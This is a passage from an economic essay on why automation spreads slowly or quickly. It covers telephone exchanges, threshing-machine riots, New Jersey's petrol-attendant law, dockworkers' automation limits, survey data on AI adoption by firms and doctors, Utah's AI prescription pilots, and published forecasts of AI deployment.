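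If α is 0.4 and β is 0.25, these costs are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.35. Automating the switchboard alone would raise costs by about 7%, while automating the whole system would cut them by more than half. A manager who tested the machine without changing anything else would correctly report that it lost money, but might seem to be resisting progress.

Size explains much of the rest. An exchange with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which passes a billion at 45,000 subscribers. If manual switching costs c per possible connection and automatic switching costs c′, the machine pays when:

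(c − c′) × Q²/2 > fixed cost of the machine

An exchange with a fifth as many subscribers would save only a twenty-fifth as much. This is like David's threshold for the reaper, except that savings fall faster as size falls. The record fits this well. By 1940 AT&T and the independents had brought dial service to 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample and 79% of the next 50, but to only 31% of those ranked from 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. Refusal could explain this pattern only if people in small towns had objected far more strongly than people in large ones.

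Britain replaced its manual telephone exchanges between 1912 and 1976, and Australia did so between 1912 and 1991. Feigenbaum and Gross use this to argue that the American delay was not peculiar to AT&T. But a single provider dominated telephone service in all three countries, so the comparison can't show whether a competitor would have moved faster. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that competition would have slowed automation by splitting customers among smaller networks, though they say this is hard to know. Refusal was probably a minor cause of the delay, since AT&T had already automated about half its system by the time of the hearings.

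### The threshing machines of 1830

English farm labourers had no union contract and mostly no vote, but they may have delayed the spread of a profitable threshing machine. Labourers threshed by hand, using flails to separate grain from its husks, and the work supplied up to half their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought more of them after 1810 as they became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. The machines were profitable only for wheat, because oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand.

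In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot. The unrest was named after "Captain Swing", a mythical figure whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers, and it grew to more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines before the end of the year. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without.

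Parishes with threshing machines may have been more prone to riots for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil to predict where farmers would buy machines, since heavy clay in England was harder to use for wheat. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and, in 1830, fewer riots, although soil had made no difference to unrest before then. With this method, they estimated that one extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, while a simple comparison of parishes gives about 0.4. Part of the gap must come from missing data, because only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had appeared in an advertisement for one. The larger estimate is hard to take literally because the average parish had 0.3 riots, but the evidence that the machines caused unrest is good.

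Evidence that the riots worked is weaker. The historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, judged them the most effective machine-breaking of the period, because threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". Voth and Caprettini (2017), in *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier version of the study they revised in 2019, tried to measure the effect by counting advertisements that mentioned threshing or mowing machines in eight of the years from 1832 to 1853. A parish at the average distance from the riots adopted 42% more machines than a parish that had been through them. The published paper leaves this result out. Farmers whose neighbours had burned barns might also have kept their machines but stopped advertising them.

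Hobsbawm doubted that the labourers held back the threshing machine alone. Some farmers put their machines in the open for the rioters to break, and so many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines that the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked them for it. English poor relief may explain part of this sympathy. Each parish had to support its own unemployed, so a farmer who dismissed his threshers kept the whole saving, while his neighbours shared the cost of feeding them until spring. A machine could therefore save money for the farmer who bought it without saving money for the parish as a whole.

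### Self-service petrol in New Jersey

Irving Reingold opened a self-service petrol station in Hackensack, New Jersey, in the late 1940s. He charged 18.9 cents a gallon when other stations charged 21.9, according to econlife (2026), so self-service evidently cost less from the start. The larger stations asked the state for a ban, citing safety and jobs, according to Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026). New Jersey banned self-service in 1949, and Oregon did the same in 1951.

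Safety may have been a fair objection then, since pumps were more dangerous. The objection was much weaker by 1988, when staff of the Federal Trade Commission (1988), the American competition regulator, wrote to a New Jersey legislator. The private body that sets fire-safety standards had dropped its opposition to self-service in the early 1970s. Insurers charged self-service stations no more for fire cover, though two charged about 30% more for liability, mainly because of risks other than fire, such as customers hurting themselves getting out of their cars. By then 48 states allowed self-service, which accounted for 78% of the petrol sold in the country.

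The commission's staff estimated that New Jersey drivers would buy 59% of their petrol at self-service pumps if they could, saving more than 16 cents on each of those gallons. By this estimate, the ban cost drivers $348 million a year, or $131 million on the most cautious assumptions. Both figures are probably too high, because they are based on the gap between full-service and self-service prices in places that have both, where stations can charge extra for full service to drivers who care least about price.

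Oregon provides a more direct test because it allowed self-service in rural counties from January 2018. The economist Vitor Melo used this change to estimate the cost of the ban, in a study summarised by the Cato Institute (2023). Reason's *Study: Jersey Girls' Refusal To Pump Gas Is Costing Everyone a Lot of Money* reports that prices in the affected counties fell by 4.4 cents a gallon. That is about 2 cents in 1986 money, while the commission's main estimate works out at 10 cents on every gallon sold in New Jersey. Rural stations have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of new pumps, so the saving could be larger in a crowded state.

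Self-service gas pumps would have paid in New Jersey, but the state's 1949 ban may not have held them back much in its first twenty years. Self-service was rare everywhere in 1949, and nearly half the states still had bans in the late 1960s, according to The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don't pump their own gas*. The ban has clearly kept self-service out since the 1970s, when drivers elsewhere switched in large numbers. Oregon ended its ban in 2023, leaving New Jersey as the only state that still has one.

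Many residents say they like the attendants. econlife's account is by a New Jersey driver who panicked at an April Fools' report that the law had been repealed. But 78% of the petrol that drivers bought in 1987 came from self-service pumps, so in practice they mostly chose the lower price. Drivers in New Jersey don't have that choice, so they never learn what the attendant costs them.

### Cranes on the East Coast

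Dockworkers control a much more valuable bottleneck than petrol stations do. In October 2024, 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) closed ports on the American East and Gulf coasts for three days. They went back to work after winning a 62% pay rise over six years, which will take the top hourly rate from $39 to $63, on condition that the two sides settle the question of automation by January (Fortune, 2025). Nearly 99% of voting members approved the final contract (Fortune, 2025). It runs until 30 September 2030, according to the *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) signed by the union and USMX, the employers' alliance.

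The contract rules out fully automated terminals. It forbids remote control of the cranes that unload ships and requires at least one union worker, who may work remotely, for each large crane in the storage yard, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. The contract also bars software from doing clerical work. An employer who breaks it may have to pay $10,000 a day.

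Suppose a terminal has 20 yard cranes working 16 hours a day, and one remote operator could safely watch four of them. Automation would save 240 operator-hours a day, worth about $15,000 at $63 an hour, or $5.5 million a year. Under the rule of one worker per crane, it would save none. Breaking the rule might be profitable if the penalty applied once to the whole terminal, but if it applied to each crane, the terminal would pay thirteen times what it saved.

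The best evidence that such machines can pay comes from Long Beach, California, where driverless trucks and cranes do all the work of moving containers at one terminal, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. West Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, which had accepted automation in earlier contracts. S&P Global reports that the union tried to offset those concessions in a later round of bargaining, with little success.

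The East Coast evidence is less clear. Three terminals there, one in Bayonne, New Jersey, and two in Virginia, already use semi-automated cranes, which the contract still permits. If the cranes were profitable everywhere, employers would presumably have built more such terminals under the earlier contracts. Either the cranes don't yet save enough at an ordinary terminal, or the staffing rules take away too much of the saving. The ILA's claim of "full protection against automation", in its statement *International Longshoremen's Association and United States Maritime Alliance Officially Sign Historic Six-Year*, is overstated, because employers can still propose new technology and an arbitrator decides if the union disagrees.

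### Why some refusals last

The cases differ most in whether a buyer could get round the people who objected.

| Machine | Way round the refusal | Who bore the cost of refusing | Delay that refusal may explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operatorless lift | Any owner could install one | Building owners | Well under 25 years |
| Automatic telephone exchange | AT&T could install it anyway | AT&T and its customers | Little |
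| Threshing machine | Army protection, but not for every barn | Farmers, who saved on poor relief | Perhaps 20 years where riots occurred |
| Self-service petrol | None inside New Jersey | Drivers, perhaps $30 a year each | About 50 years so far |
| Automated port cranes | None on the same coast | Shipping lines and their customers | Until 2030 at least |

To stop a machine, a group that controls a bottleneck also needs a contract or a law that keeps the replacement out. Lift operators and dockworkers could both bring a city's business to a halt, but a landlord could replace the operators in one building without asking anyone else, and each strike gave landlords another reason to do so. The dockworkers' contract covers ports from Maine to Texas, so a shipping company that wants an automated terminal can't just move to a port down the coast. It would have to send its cargo through the West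 Coast and pay to carry it across the country.

New Jersey's law does this for every station in the state, so no rival can open a cheaper one next door, as Reingold did. Drivers could fill up in New York or Pennsylvania, but they had little reason to, because New Jersey's petrol tax was among the lowest in the country until 2016.

A refusal is also easier to keep up when it costs each person little. By Melo's figures, a household with three drivers would save $90 a year with self-service, about eight cents a day per driver. Few people would write to a legislator about that, but a station owner who fears cheaper rivals has a lot to lose. The R Street Institute's *Jersey strong—but not strong enough to pump gas* notes that no labour union took either side on one repeal bill. The saving was also disputed. In 2022 the president of the state senate said that "no data" supported the idea that self-service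 would save residents money, according to an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) co-written by the researcher behind the Oregon estimate.

A ban may not last even if it costs each driver little. Nearly half the states banned self-service gasoline in the late 1960s, but roughly nine in ten of those bans were gone by 1992, leaving only New Jersey's and Oregon's. They disappeared as pumps became safer and drivers saw lower prices in other states. A forecaster who took New Jersey as typical would greatly overestimate how long bans usually last.

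Workers' other options matter too. Caprettini and Voth found that each threshing machine was associated with about a third as much unrest in parishes near manufacturing towns as in those farther away, a result they treat as suggestive. Labourers near towns could presumably find other work. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that after machines replaced telephone operators, young women entering the labour market were as likely to have a job as before, because clerical and service work grew. Operators who lost their jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later. But the machines arrived city by city, so few operators faced losing their jobs at any one time.

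Some workers were better able to resist machines because their skills were scarce. The shearmen of Wiltshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand, attacked mills in 1802 and kept machines out of the town of Trowbridge until the wars with France ended in 1815. Hobsbawm argues that such resistance lasted because the workers were organised and controlled who could do the work. Small cloth-makers who feared larger, mechanised rivals sympathised with them, much as established petrol stations later wanted protection from Reingold.

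The dockworkers won a pay rise as well as limits on machines, and the rise may make their refusal harder to maintain because it gives employers more to gain from automation. A machine that replaces a worker on the top rate will save 62% more in wages when the contract expires in 2030 than it did in 2024.

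## Are cost and acceptance shaping the spread of frontier AI?

The dockworkers' contract already limits some uses of AI because it keeps software out of clerical work. Few other workers have such a contract. Anyone with a phone can use ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in November 2022, without asking an employer, a union or a licensing board. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, can therefore spread among people well before it changes how firms work or whom they employ.

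### Users, firms and jobs

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). It had 900 million in late February, according to CTV News, which adds that OpenAI had expected to pass a billion sooner but met stronger competition. Far fewer people hand work over to the software. About 35 million a week, roughly 3% of the total, used ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's agents for office work and programming, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

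In the United States, the share of adults who used generative AI outside work rose from 36% in August 2024 to 50% in November 2025. The share of workers who used it on the job rose from 33% to 41%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

Figures for firms vary much more, because researchers count different things. Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then widened the question from "producing goods or services" to any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. By early October 2026 it was 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

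FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. The figure appears to come from Ramp, a business spending company. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that Ramp's figure of 55.9% covers only businesses in its own transaction data, not all American firms. He also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, but 36% of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

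| What researchers counted | Latest figure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users worldwide | 1.2 billion | September 2026 |
| Weekly users of OpenAI's work and coding agents | 35 million | September 2026 |
| American workers who use generative AI on the job | 41% | November 2025 |
| American firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | early October 2026 |
| Firms in Ramp's data that paid for AI | 55.9% | September 2026 |
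| American businesses reporting that AI had cut their employment | 2.0% | winter 2025–26 |

The Census figures are the best measure of diffusion speed because the sample represents the whole country. If every firm eventually adopts, the rise from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% under eleven months later implies a steepness of about 0.5 a year, or just under nine years to go from 10% to 90%. The earlier question gives almost the same steepness. Greene and colleagues' median for technologies that firms buy was 27 years, so AI is spreading about three times as fast. But a firm counts as a user if one employee has asked a chatbot for help with an advertisement, which is much easier than installing a robot.

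These data can mislead over short periods. In September 2025 a chart by Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, appeared to show large companies giving up on AI, with use falling from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Under the wider question, use among firms with at least 250 employees had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

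Workers seem to be ahead of their employers in using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that firms using AI in late 2025 employed 32% of the workforce covered by the Census survey. In a separate survey, 41% of workers said they used AI. The gap is uncertain because the surveys cover slightly different groups and ask different questions. If the figures are comparable, at least a fifth of the people using AI at work had employers who reported not using it. Those workers probably don't want to keep AI out of their workplaces.

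### Few jobs lost so far

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. These percentages presumably cover only firms that used AI, because 5.4% reported a change in the first round, when only about 5% of all firms used it. If so, AI had cut employment at fewer than four in a thousand American firms by early 2026.

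*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over the next three years, while executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7%. This difference in expectations may be one reason few workers have organised against AI.

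Layoffs that employers attribute to AI are a less reliable measure. A company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and a job it never fills doesn't appear as a layoff. The effect may show first in hiring, a worry Hunt and Hunt had about robots in 1983. AEI's *Did the Canaries Just Die?* (2025) describes evidence that AI may be reducing entry-level employment among people with four-year degrees. Others attributed the weak market for graduates to overhiring during the pandemic or to economic uncertainty.

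### What AI work costs

In an early test of the cost argument, Svanberg and colleagues estimated in 2024 that automation was worthwhile for tasks accounting for only 23% of the pay for vision work. They assumed that firms would build and maintain a system for each job. In the follow-up, Li and colleagues measured the difficulty of more than 420 tasks by counting the separate judgements each task needs and the possible answers to each judgement. One task needs 20 judgements with two possible answers each, while a zoologist identifying animals might make a single judgement among 500 species. ChatGPT supplied the initial estimates, so they are rough.

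A general-purpose model changes this calculation because one model can do many such tasks without separate training for each. In Svanberg and colleagues' example, five bakers spend time worth about $14,400 a year checking ingredients. Suppose the bakery took 1,000 photographs a day and paid one cent to have a general model check each. That would cost $3,650 a year and leave $10,750 for the camera and for someone to act on the results.

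The price of such work is still falling. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which is nearly as capable as the company's GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's annual event. If the bakery's bill fell by the same proportion, to $730, its saving before other costs would rise from $10,750 to $13,670.

The 80% price cut produces a gain of only 27%, because the model was already cheap compared with the bakers. The remaining obstacles are in the bakery itself. The time saved adds up to less than a third of one job and is spread over five people, so the owner can't cut a position. Unless the bakers have other useful work to do, the bakery doesn't benefit financially from the time saved. This may help explain why so many firms use AI without employing fewer people.

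Price matters more for heavy users. At the same event, OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month subscription with 25 times the allowance of its Plus plan. For an employee who costs $30 an hour, the subscription would have to save 200 hours a year, or nearly four hours a week, to break even. OpenAI also began selling a version of Astra that runs up to eight times as fast for six times the price, which suggests that some customers care more about speed than price.

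If cost is holding firms back, the price cut should bring in new ones, but the effect will be hard to measure. The latest Census figures run only to 4 October, five days after the announcement. On 19 October, following an executive order, the Bureau changed its question again. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence. A change in the next figures could come from the price, the new name or both.

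### Do high-wage firms adopt sooner?

If cost drives adoption, employers who pay more should also adopt first. The evidence so far fits this but can't confirm it. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms used AI more, and productive firms tend to pay more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI. These industries pay well, but their employees also spend most of the day writing and calculating on computers, the work AI models do best.

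To separate the effect of wages from that of the type of work, a researcher would have to compare similar firms in high-wage and low-wage cities, as economists did for banks and cash machines, because a national average combines the two effects.

AI use falls from 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees to 21.1% among those with five to nine, but rises to 23.3% among firms with fewer than five. If AI required a large purchase, as David's reaper did, the smallest firms should have the lowest use. Subscriptions don't require one, and an owner who works alone or with two assistants can start without consulting anyone. Large firms may lead partly because they have more departments in which somebody might be using AI.

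Adoption within firms is also shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. This looks like the early years of electric motors in factories.

### Which jobs would Americans hand over?

The acceptance argument depends on evidence of what people would refuse even if it were cheap. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School looked for such evidence in a 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*. They surveyed 2,357 American adults, who each rated a sample of occupations from a list of 940. They rated each occupation twice, first for AI as it was and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than a person and at a lower cost.

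Support for automation rose from 30% to 58% of 940 occupations (from about 280 to 545), according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Most of the new support was for jobs such as clerk, transport planner and data entry keyer.

Friis and Riley also built a scale for moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever its benefits. Clergy, childcare workers and therapists scored high on it, and opposition to automating those jobs did not weaken when the AI was better and cheaper. Such jobs are a small subset of the list, so the 42% of occupations that still lacked support include many that people didn't rule out on principle. A different description of the AI might have won support for some of them.

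The experiment is a better measure of resistance than the general surveys on technology that Greene and colleagues used, because participants judged particular jobs. It has three weaknesses for forecasting, though:

- The imagined AI was both better and cheaper, so the 28-point rise can't show how much of the resistance would yield to price alone.
- Participants answered as members of the public. They weren't choosing a therapist for themselves or defending their own jobs.
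- Rating the same job twice may have hinted at what the researchers expected, and some participants may have gone along with it.

Cashiers show how little public approval of automation can matter. Friis and Riley put them among the jobs where acceptance of AI is already ahead of what it can do, yet Rhode Island passed its checkout law eight months after their paper came out. The general public may not mind losing cashiers, but the legislature listened to the people who did.

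People can also start using AI before they approve of it. People say they would refuse an AI therapist, yet Utah passed a law in 2025 to protect users of mental health chatbots, presumably because some residents were already using them. Someone who thinks AI should not replace therapists may still type a worry into a chatbot at night, when no therapist is available.

### Doctors' worries and doctors' use

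Doctors are a useful test because many of them have doubts about AI and they can choose not to use it. In early 2026, the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reported that 81% of doctors "use AI in their practices", up from 38% in 2023.

The full report, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), defines the 81% as doctors with "any awareness or use" of AI in their practice. That includes 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who used AI for at least one purpose was 72%, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. That is still very fast growth, though the survey was voluntary and doctors interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

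| What doctors use AI for | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

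Doctors mostly use AI for reading and paperwork. Among their uses of AI, only translation grew less than help with diagnosis. Most of these uses would probably rank at level one, tools that only assist, on the four-level scale in *Global Automation Atlas*.

They use AI far more than their enthusiasm for it would suggest. Only 37% were more excited than concerned about AI, and 40% were equally excited and concerned. About 88% were at least mildly worried that doctors would lose skills. In 2023, 30% were more excited than concerned, and that figure alone would have given a forecaster little reason to expect use to nearly double in three years.

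Doctors gave high ratings to proof of safety from a trusted body, privacy and cover under ordinary malpractice insurance as things that would encourage them to adopt more AI. They rated recommendations from colleagues lower, but people may underrate how much their colleagues influence them. Iowa farmers told Ryan and Gross the opposite about their neighbours. Doctors ranked clear rules on liability first among possible regulations.

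Kent Applied's chart shows that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October 2026, slightly more than the 24.6% of all firms. Licensing has not kept AI out of the industry, but it still stops AI from operating without licensed professionals, as it does in radiology.

### Utah suspends the rule

State and federal laws in the United States reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. In January 2026 Utah announced the country's first state-approved programme in which AI takes part in decisions to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Patients with chronic conditions answer questions from a chatbot made by Doctronic, a health technology company. If the chatbot finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise,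 it refers the patient to a doctor.

Utah did this through its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can set aside a state rule for one company for up to a year, with at most two extensions. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that Utah relaxed several rules for Doctronic, including those on professional licences and on what each profession may do.

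In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a pilot that goes further, because its AI can start a treatment. It offers adults creams and other topical medicines for acne, from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance and can't treat severe acne. Doctors check less as each pilot progresses:

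| Pilot | Doctor approves beforehand | Later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 renewals in each group of drugs | About 10% of prescriptions |
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First stage, 100 patients | Daily review for 500 patients, then a weekly sample |

The details about Doctronic come from *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note by the law firm Dinsmore, and those about Nolla come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

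These checks largely decide whether the machine has a cost advantage. Doctronic charges $4 a renewal. If a doctor who costs $150 an hour takes two minutes to approve each one, the review costs $5 and the company loses money on every renewal. If doctors check only one renewal in ten, the average review cost falls to 50 cents. The safety specialist proposed for Boston's robotaxis would also add labor costs and reduce any cost advantage.

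Passing the test would cost little in total, however. Utah now requires 250 renewals for each group of drugs, up from 250 in total. If there were 20 groups, doctors would have to review 5,000 renewals, costing about $25,000 of their time. A bigger obstacle is finding enough patients in one state. About three months after launch, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had heard of no serious safety incidents but didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

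Nolla's first stage can't be meant to make a profit, since a hundred patients at $4.99 would bring in about $500 a month. The company is spending money to gather evidence that might persuade regulators to let it go further, much as Waymo's investors fund rides that lose money.

Utah also had to decide who pays for mistakes, the question that doctors in the AMA survey most wanted answered. A licensed doctor's name goes on every prescription. Nolla must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure itself. The state's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. These conditions address the insurance problem that also hinders AI-only reading of scans.

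In March 2026, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the Doctronic programme, citing side effects and drug interactions. The board's head, Alan Smith, said it had learned of the launch from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The programme continued, and the board has since set up a working group to review proposals. The board had no veto because a different agency signs the agreements. Dockworkers, by contrast, were backed by a contract, and New Jersey's petrol stations by a law.

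Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software may be a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene over Doctronic, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). If it did intervene, the pilots could end even if Utah wanted them to continue.

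### Licences and contracts elsewhere

Some other governments are loosening their rules on AI, while others are tightening them. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed formal licences for AI medical services, ABC News reports. In the US Senate, Ted Cruz introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let AI developers avoid federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Illinois barred AI from providing therapy in August 2025, although licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. The Illinois law protects one of the jobs that Friis and Riley found people unwilling to hand over at any price, so both the public's objection and the profession's interest favour it.

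Labour contracts that limit AI are rarer, because a union has to be strong enough to win them. Besides the dockworkers', the best-known is the one the Writers Guild of America won for Hollywood's screenwriters in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months. Under it, studios can't treat AI's output as a writer's work or require writers to use AI. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, so the contract protects their pay and credit without keeping the software out of their work.

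## What do forecasts of AI deployment assume about cost and acceptance?

The screenwriters' contract limits AI in one trade. Forecasters disagree about how much similar rules will slow AI deployment across the economy, and their forecasts differ by decades. Few explicitly state their assumptions about cost or acceptance, so readers have to infer them from the arguments.

### Speed limits

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change. Like Grubler, they separate invention and innovation from diffusion, which may need new laws, habits and ways of organising a firm. AI methods can therefore improve quickly while the economy changes slowly.

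The later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* names some of the obstacles to deployment. Companies have to build products, change how their staff work and deal with regulation. The essay doesn't list price among these obstacles, so cheaper models would presumably not change the forecast much. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan expected AI's effects to unfold "over decades" and compared AI with the electrification of factories.

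Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes this evidence at length in order to dispute it. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for using older methods, because testers can't foresee every situation in which a complex model will be used. Their example is a tool from the software company Epic for spotting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

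They also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point.

The 50 uses are a narrow sample. Courts, insurers and public agencies make most of these decisions, and they have a lot to lose from a mistake, so their caution is a poor guide to work where a wrong answer does little harm.

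### The fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks that the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for sepsis in 2025, but 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their hospitals. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, only 17% of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis, so the 76% figure probably covers a broader range of uses or doctors who were keener on AI.

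The group also argues that wide diffusion matters less than use by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory can use its own model as soon as the model works, and few regulations restrict this. The group accepts that industry faces more barriers, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned this view into a scenario, *AI 2027*, about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The American military starts buying OpenBrain's services in late 2026, but procurement rules slow integration. Meanwhile, OpenBrain keeps its best model in-house and uses it for research. By March 2027, the company has AI labour equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Progress is only four times as fast, however, because other parts of research hold it back, and the company keeps its human engineers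 to manage the software.

Life outside the laboratory could change much less. Kokotajlo said in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) that if things went well, most people's lives in 2030 might be largely the same, with "special economic zones" of robot factories nearby. His view of ordinary deployment is therefore closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the dates suggest.

The group has since revised its forecasts in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. At that pace, the automated coder that the scenario places in March 2027 would arrive around November 2027.

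In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. These forecasts are about what software could do, so they can come true before any employer has displaced a worker.

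Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has multiplied the pace of Anthropic's progress by about 1.7. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, and they haven't settled why it was wrong. Because their forecasts changed this much in three months, they could change again.

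One of their methods shows how little room these models leave for acceptance. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, measure uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a laboratory's software engineers. They assume that the gain above 1 keeps doubling:

uplift after t months = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u is today's uplift and d is the doubling time in months. If u were 1.5 and d were 6, both invented values, engineers would be nine times as fast after two years. The equation has no term for whether people permit the technology's use, which is reasonable for a laboratory but much less so for a hospital.

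These forecasts also use revenue to measure progress. Revenue depends on what customers are allowed to buy as well as on what models can do, so a licensing law that kept customers from buying would make the models look less capable than they are.

### Investment and rivalry

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model from a research group that tracks AI trends. It links the computing power that goes into AI to the automation of work, and then to economic growth. Investors in the model put more money into AI as it pays better, and adjustment costs slow them down. In a common textbook version, a firm with capital K that invests I in a year pays a surcharge of:

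(φ/2) × (I/K)² × K

The constant φ measures how disruptive the change is. Investing twice as fast costs four times as much per year for half as many years, or about twice as much in total. This is a sensible way to represent a reorganisation, which a firm can speed up by paying more, but not a ban, which a firm can't pay to avoid. Users of *GATE* can add policy interventions, but they have to supply the policy themselves.

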